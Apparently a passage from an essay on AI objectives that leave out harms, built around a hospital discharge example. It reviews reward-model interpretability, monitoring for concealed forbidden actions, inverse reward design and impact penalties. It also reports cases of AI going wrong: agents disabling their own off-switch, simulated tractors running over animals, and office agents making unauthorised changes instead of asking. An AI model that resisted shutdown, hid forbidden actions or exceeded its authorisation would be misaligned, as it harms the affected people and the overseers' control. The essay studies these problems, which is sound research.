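| Random | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |

The table shows how often the network picked the right answer. Random directions did nearly as well as the selected features, presumably because almost any 256 directions preserve much of the information in the activations. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the selected features are the ones raters cared about.

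SparseRM also discards any feature that appears in every answer or in none. If no answer in the data contains a warning, the difference for a warning feature is 0 − 0, and if every answer contains one, it is 1 − 1. Its list therefore leaves out effects that could not be recorded in the labels.

### When an effect is missing from the list

Suppose the hospital lists the features of its reward model and finds none about deaths at home. The model may have such a feature but give it almost no weight. It may instead represent the danger through a combination of features for urgency, old age and living alone, none of which has "death" in its description. Or the feature may never have been active because the answers used to make the list never mentioned the danger. Zhang and colleagues could describe fewer features than SARM contains because some are rarely active and their test set was limited.

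Editing answers can help distinguish some of these cases. If adding a warning changes the score, the reward model responds to it and the list was incomplete. If the score stays the same but some features change, the model detects the warning but gives it no net weight. If neither changes, the hospital can't tell whether the model or the autoencoder misses the warning, since the autoencoder reproduces the activations only approximately.

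The hospital can run this check only because it already knows about the deaths. A list of features is much more useful for finding a reward nobody intended, such as one for polite closings, because that reward appears on the list even if nobody suspected it.

### Why a planted objective is easier to find

A developer could test its inspectors by secretly training a chatbot to recommend one brand of painkiller and asking them to work out what is wrong with it. The inspectors would therefore know there was something to find. The brand would keep turning up in the chatbot's answers, the training data would contain examples of the recommendation, and some of the chatbot's internal features would probably be active whenever it mentioned the brand. One odd recommendation would be enough to suggest a hypothesis, which the inspectors could confirm with a few more questions.

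A chatbot that takes no account of deaths at home gives advice that looks normal. Every answer leaves out thousands of things, nearly all of them rightly, so an omission doesn't stand out. If inspectors found the painkiller, that would show they can detect something added to a model, but it would be little evidence that they would notice something missing.

A fairer test would be to take a preference dataset, delete every answer that mentions one kind of danger, train a reward model on the rest, and ask inspectors which danger is missing. They would probably have to start from a list of dangers and probe for each, so their success would depend heavily on the quality of the list.

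The tools are also still developing. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand models fully to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers need to inspect activations directly. Anthropic already monitors its models with some of these tools, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

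This kind of monitoring looks for misbehaviour in a model's reasoning, such as a plan to cover up a forbidden action. If deaths at home never enter that reasoning, the monitor has nothing to detect.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Since inspection can miss an omission, researchers have also designed systems to behave cautiously when their objective may be incomplete. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward omits lava because she was thinking only of dirt and grass, so the robot drives into lava when it comes to some.

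Their remedy is to treat the reward that Alice wrote as evidence about what she wanted in the places she was thinking of. Let v be the weights she wrote and w a possible set of weights that she really holds. In slightly simplified notation,

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees Alice's reward. φ(v) lists how much of each feature, such as grass, the robot meets on average if it follows v in the places she considered, so w·φ(v) is how good that behaviour is under w. β measures how skilled she is at writing rewards, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written. A set of weights w becomes more probable if, under w, her reward leads to better behaviour than most of the alternatives would.

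None of the places she considered contains lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero whatever she writes. Her choice therefore gives no information about the lava weight, just as the 100 pairs of answers without warnings gave none about warnings. Inverse reward design leaves that weight as uncertain as it was before, whereas a ridge penalty would have set it to zero.

Uncertainty about the weight on lava does not by itself keep the robot out of it. In an invented example, each step reduces the reward by 1, the route through the lava takes 5 steps, and the route around it takes 9. The weight on lava is equally likely to be 10, 0 or −10.

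| Weight on lava | Value of going through | Value of going around |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | −9 |
| 0 | −5 | −9 |
| −10 | −15 | −9 |
| Average | −5 | −9 |
| Worst case | −15 | −9 |

A robot that maximises its average reward drives through the lava, while one that maximises its worst-case reward goes around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used roughly the second rule. They acknowledge that it would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and they suggest that the robot should ask the designer in such cases.

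On small simulated maps where 5% of the squares were lava, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when neither had a lava detector and both saw only 50 raw measurements per square. Both did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava, much as the hospital's form has no field for a death at home, and the literal robot was fairly likely to meet lava labelled as a target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make, because it had to work out Alice's possible rewards from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels instead of the raw measurements.

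The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) retains this requirement. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines the rewards. This would help with lava if at least one environment contained some.

Lava is a favourable example because it was absent from the places Alice considered. The hospital's patients were dying at home all along, and the managers did not see it. Suppose a system knows the true harms in world A and thinks it equally likely that the managers care about all harms or only about recorded ones. The managers wrote an objective that leads to early discharge when they could have written one that leads to late discharge. Early discharge causes 120 harms and late discharge 110, so with β = 0.1 the formula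 implies that managers who cared about all harms would write such an objective 27% of the time. Managers who cared only about recorded harms, of which early discharge causes 80 and late discharge 100, would do so 88% of the time. The system's confidence that the managers don't care about deaths at home rises from 50% to 77%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formula allows for designers who make random mistakes. But if designers leave out an effect because nobody told them about it, the formula treats the omission as a preference. The researchers leave such systematic errors to later work.

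### Penalising unneeded change

An *impact penalty* is a term in an objective that discourages changes the task does not require. The designer has to choose a way to measure how much an action changes the world, but doesn't have to list the harmful changes.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define it by what the agent could still achieve afterwards. Besides the main reward R, the designer supplies some auxiliary rewards, which stand for other goals the agent might have had. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could collect of auxiliary reward i, counting later rewards slightly less, if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that reward alone. Let ∅ mean doing nothing for one step. Then

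penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Breaking a vase changes how well the agent could pursue any goal that involves the vase, so the agent is penalized for it even if R has no term for vases. If the attainable rewards add up to 50 when the agent does nothing, and an action changes them by 10 in total, the penalty with λ = 0.67 is about 0.13.

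An agent penalised for side effects behaves differently depending on the baseline used to measure them. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent would try to stop the hands of a clock. Another possible baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt could then collect its reward and put the vase back on the belt, because without the robot the vase would have been destroyed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems.

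The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that prevents people from switching it off can pursue its goals for longer, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

Turner and colleagues tested the method on five small grid puzzles, where five random auxiliary rewards were enough to produce the cautious behaviour. But the version that learned without a model of the puzzle failed when it could disable its own off-switch. The penalty compared disabling the switch with doing nothing for one step. Shutdown came only after a second step, so an agent that had done nothing once could still disable the switch. This made the penalty 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would have made it 250. The proposed remedy is to simulate several steps ahead, which requires a model of what happens next. A hospital would need to model what happens in patients' homes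 over the following month.

Doing nothing isn't always safe either, since a hospital system that does nothing leaves every patient in bed. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this research uses the baseline to measure change, not to judge how good the result is. The paper also describes Kosoy's proposal for a reference value based on the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human. In the hospital, the agent would delegate to the ward's doctors, who know little more about deaths at home than the record shows.

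### Revising the objective over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose theorem describes how optimisation drives uncounted attributes to their minimum, also analyse two remedies. One is a system that leaves every uncounted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. The recommendation service that started at (3, 3, 6, 6) would raise revenue and engagement quality to 3.74 each and stop, increasing the true total from 18 to 19.48. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer no way to hold a large and unknown set of attributes fixed, and they expect this to remain difficult.

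The other remedy is to let the designer replace the objective or switch the system off at regular intervals. The true value provably rises between revisions if several conditions hold.

The designer has to count the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. The measure of this is *sensitivity*, the value of a little more of an attribute divided by what it costs:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

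For the recommendation service, each attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ), so the scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. At the start, revenue and engagement quality have a sensitivity of 1/6, compared with 1/12 for diversity and well-being, and counting only the first two is the right choice. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the guarantee ends. A designer who doesn't intervene at that point loses everything the service sacrifices afterwards.

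The system must also be efficient, meaning it gives up an uncounted attribute only to gain something it counts, and gives up no more than necessary. A wasteful system could destroy well-being for a trivial increase in revenue, and the only safe response would be to switch it off at once. The system must also change the world slowly relative to how often the designer revises its objective, and it must not interfere with the designer's ability to make those revisions.

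Combining the two remedies works even better. At each revision, the designer counts only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system holds the others fixed. The service starts from (3, 3, 6, 6). It first balances revenue against diversity, which brings both to 5.24, and then engagement quality against well-being, which brings both to 4.74. The total is then 19.97, and two more rounds bring it to 20, the best possible.

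All this assumes that the designer sees the current level of every attribute at each revision, including those the objective omits, such as well-being. A hospital that revised its discharge objective every month from the same record would repeat the same omission each time. It would come closer to meeting the assumption if it telephoned a random sample of households before each revision.

### Effects outside the system's description of the world

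These remedies work only if the data distinguish the outcomes that matter. Inverse reward design can make a robot cautious about lava only if the robot's measurements distinguish lava from dirt. Random auxiliary rewards worked in the grid puzzles because each one gave a separate value to every possible situation, including every position of the crate or the vase. If two situations have the same description, every Qᵢ is the same for both, and no penalty can distinguish them. If a hospital's discharge system has no data on patients after they leave, its description of a patient is the same whether the patient is alive or dead a week later.

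*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary rewards with scores from several overseers. An effect that none of the overseers scores therefore adds nothing to the penalty.

A general measure of change would probably register a catastrophe even if nobody had thought of it. A mass fire, for example, changes what anyone could do in a city. But the measure could miss deaths scattered across a city.

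A more recent reply is that language models are trained on text about almost everything people care about, so they don't need a designer to supply a feature for each effect. A general instruction to behave well might then cover effects that the objective omits. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, September 2026) tested something close to this. Nine language models each drove a pair of simulated tractors to harvest as much corn as possible. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually used 2 units of fuel. The tractors had fuel to spare.

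One version of the instructions told the models that their score included their morality, without defining it or mentioning animals. The researchers compared instructions for six reasoning models, and five of them killed fewer than 6% of the animals they met under this version. When the researchers removed the references to morality, all six killed more than 84%. The models almost never hit rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they were able to steer around obstacles. They could also recognize a pig and detect that one was in the way, but without the moral instruction they rarely avoided it.

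The general instruction therefore worked, but not robustly. Adding four lines about how the tractor drives raised the share of animals killed from 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neutral text of the same length had no such effect. The test was also easier than the hospital's problem in that each prompt mentioned the animal when the model had to choose, whereas no prompt for a discharge system would identify a particular patient who is going to die at home.

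Another approach is to list what an agent may change and treat every other change as a fault. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies this approach to 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For example, an agent asked to cancel one meeting in a series may change only that meeting. If it cancels the whole series, the test counts this as collateral damage, even if nobody foresaw that mistake.

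Across 11 models, agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all attempts and in 12.8% of those that achieved the user's goal. A model's success rate was a poor guide to how often it made unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 achieved the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Models released since then may do better.

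Ambiguous requests caused many of the unauthorised changes. When two emails fitted the user's description, for example, agents often picked one and forwarded it, although their instructions told them to ask. They acted without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous tasks. Without those tasks, the share of successful attempts with unauthorised changes falls to 4.1%. Training on mistakes may not be enough to correct this. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compares several ways of training agents on negative examples, and none of the resulting agents learned to ask which contact the user meant.

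A list of permitted changes protects against actions that go beyond the task, but not against the consequences of the task itself, and the benchmark does not measure how much harm a change does. The hospital has authorised its system to discharge patients, so a test of this kind would pass an early discharge that ended in a death at home.
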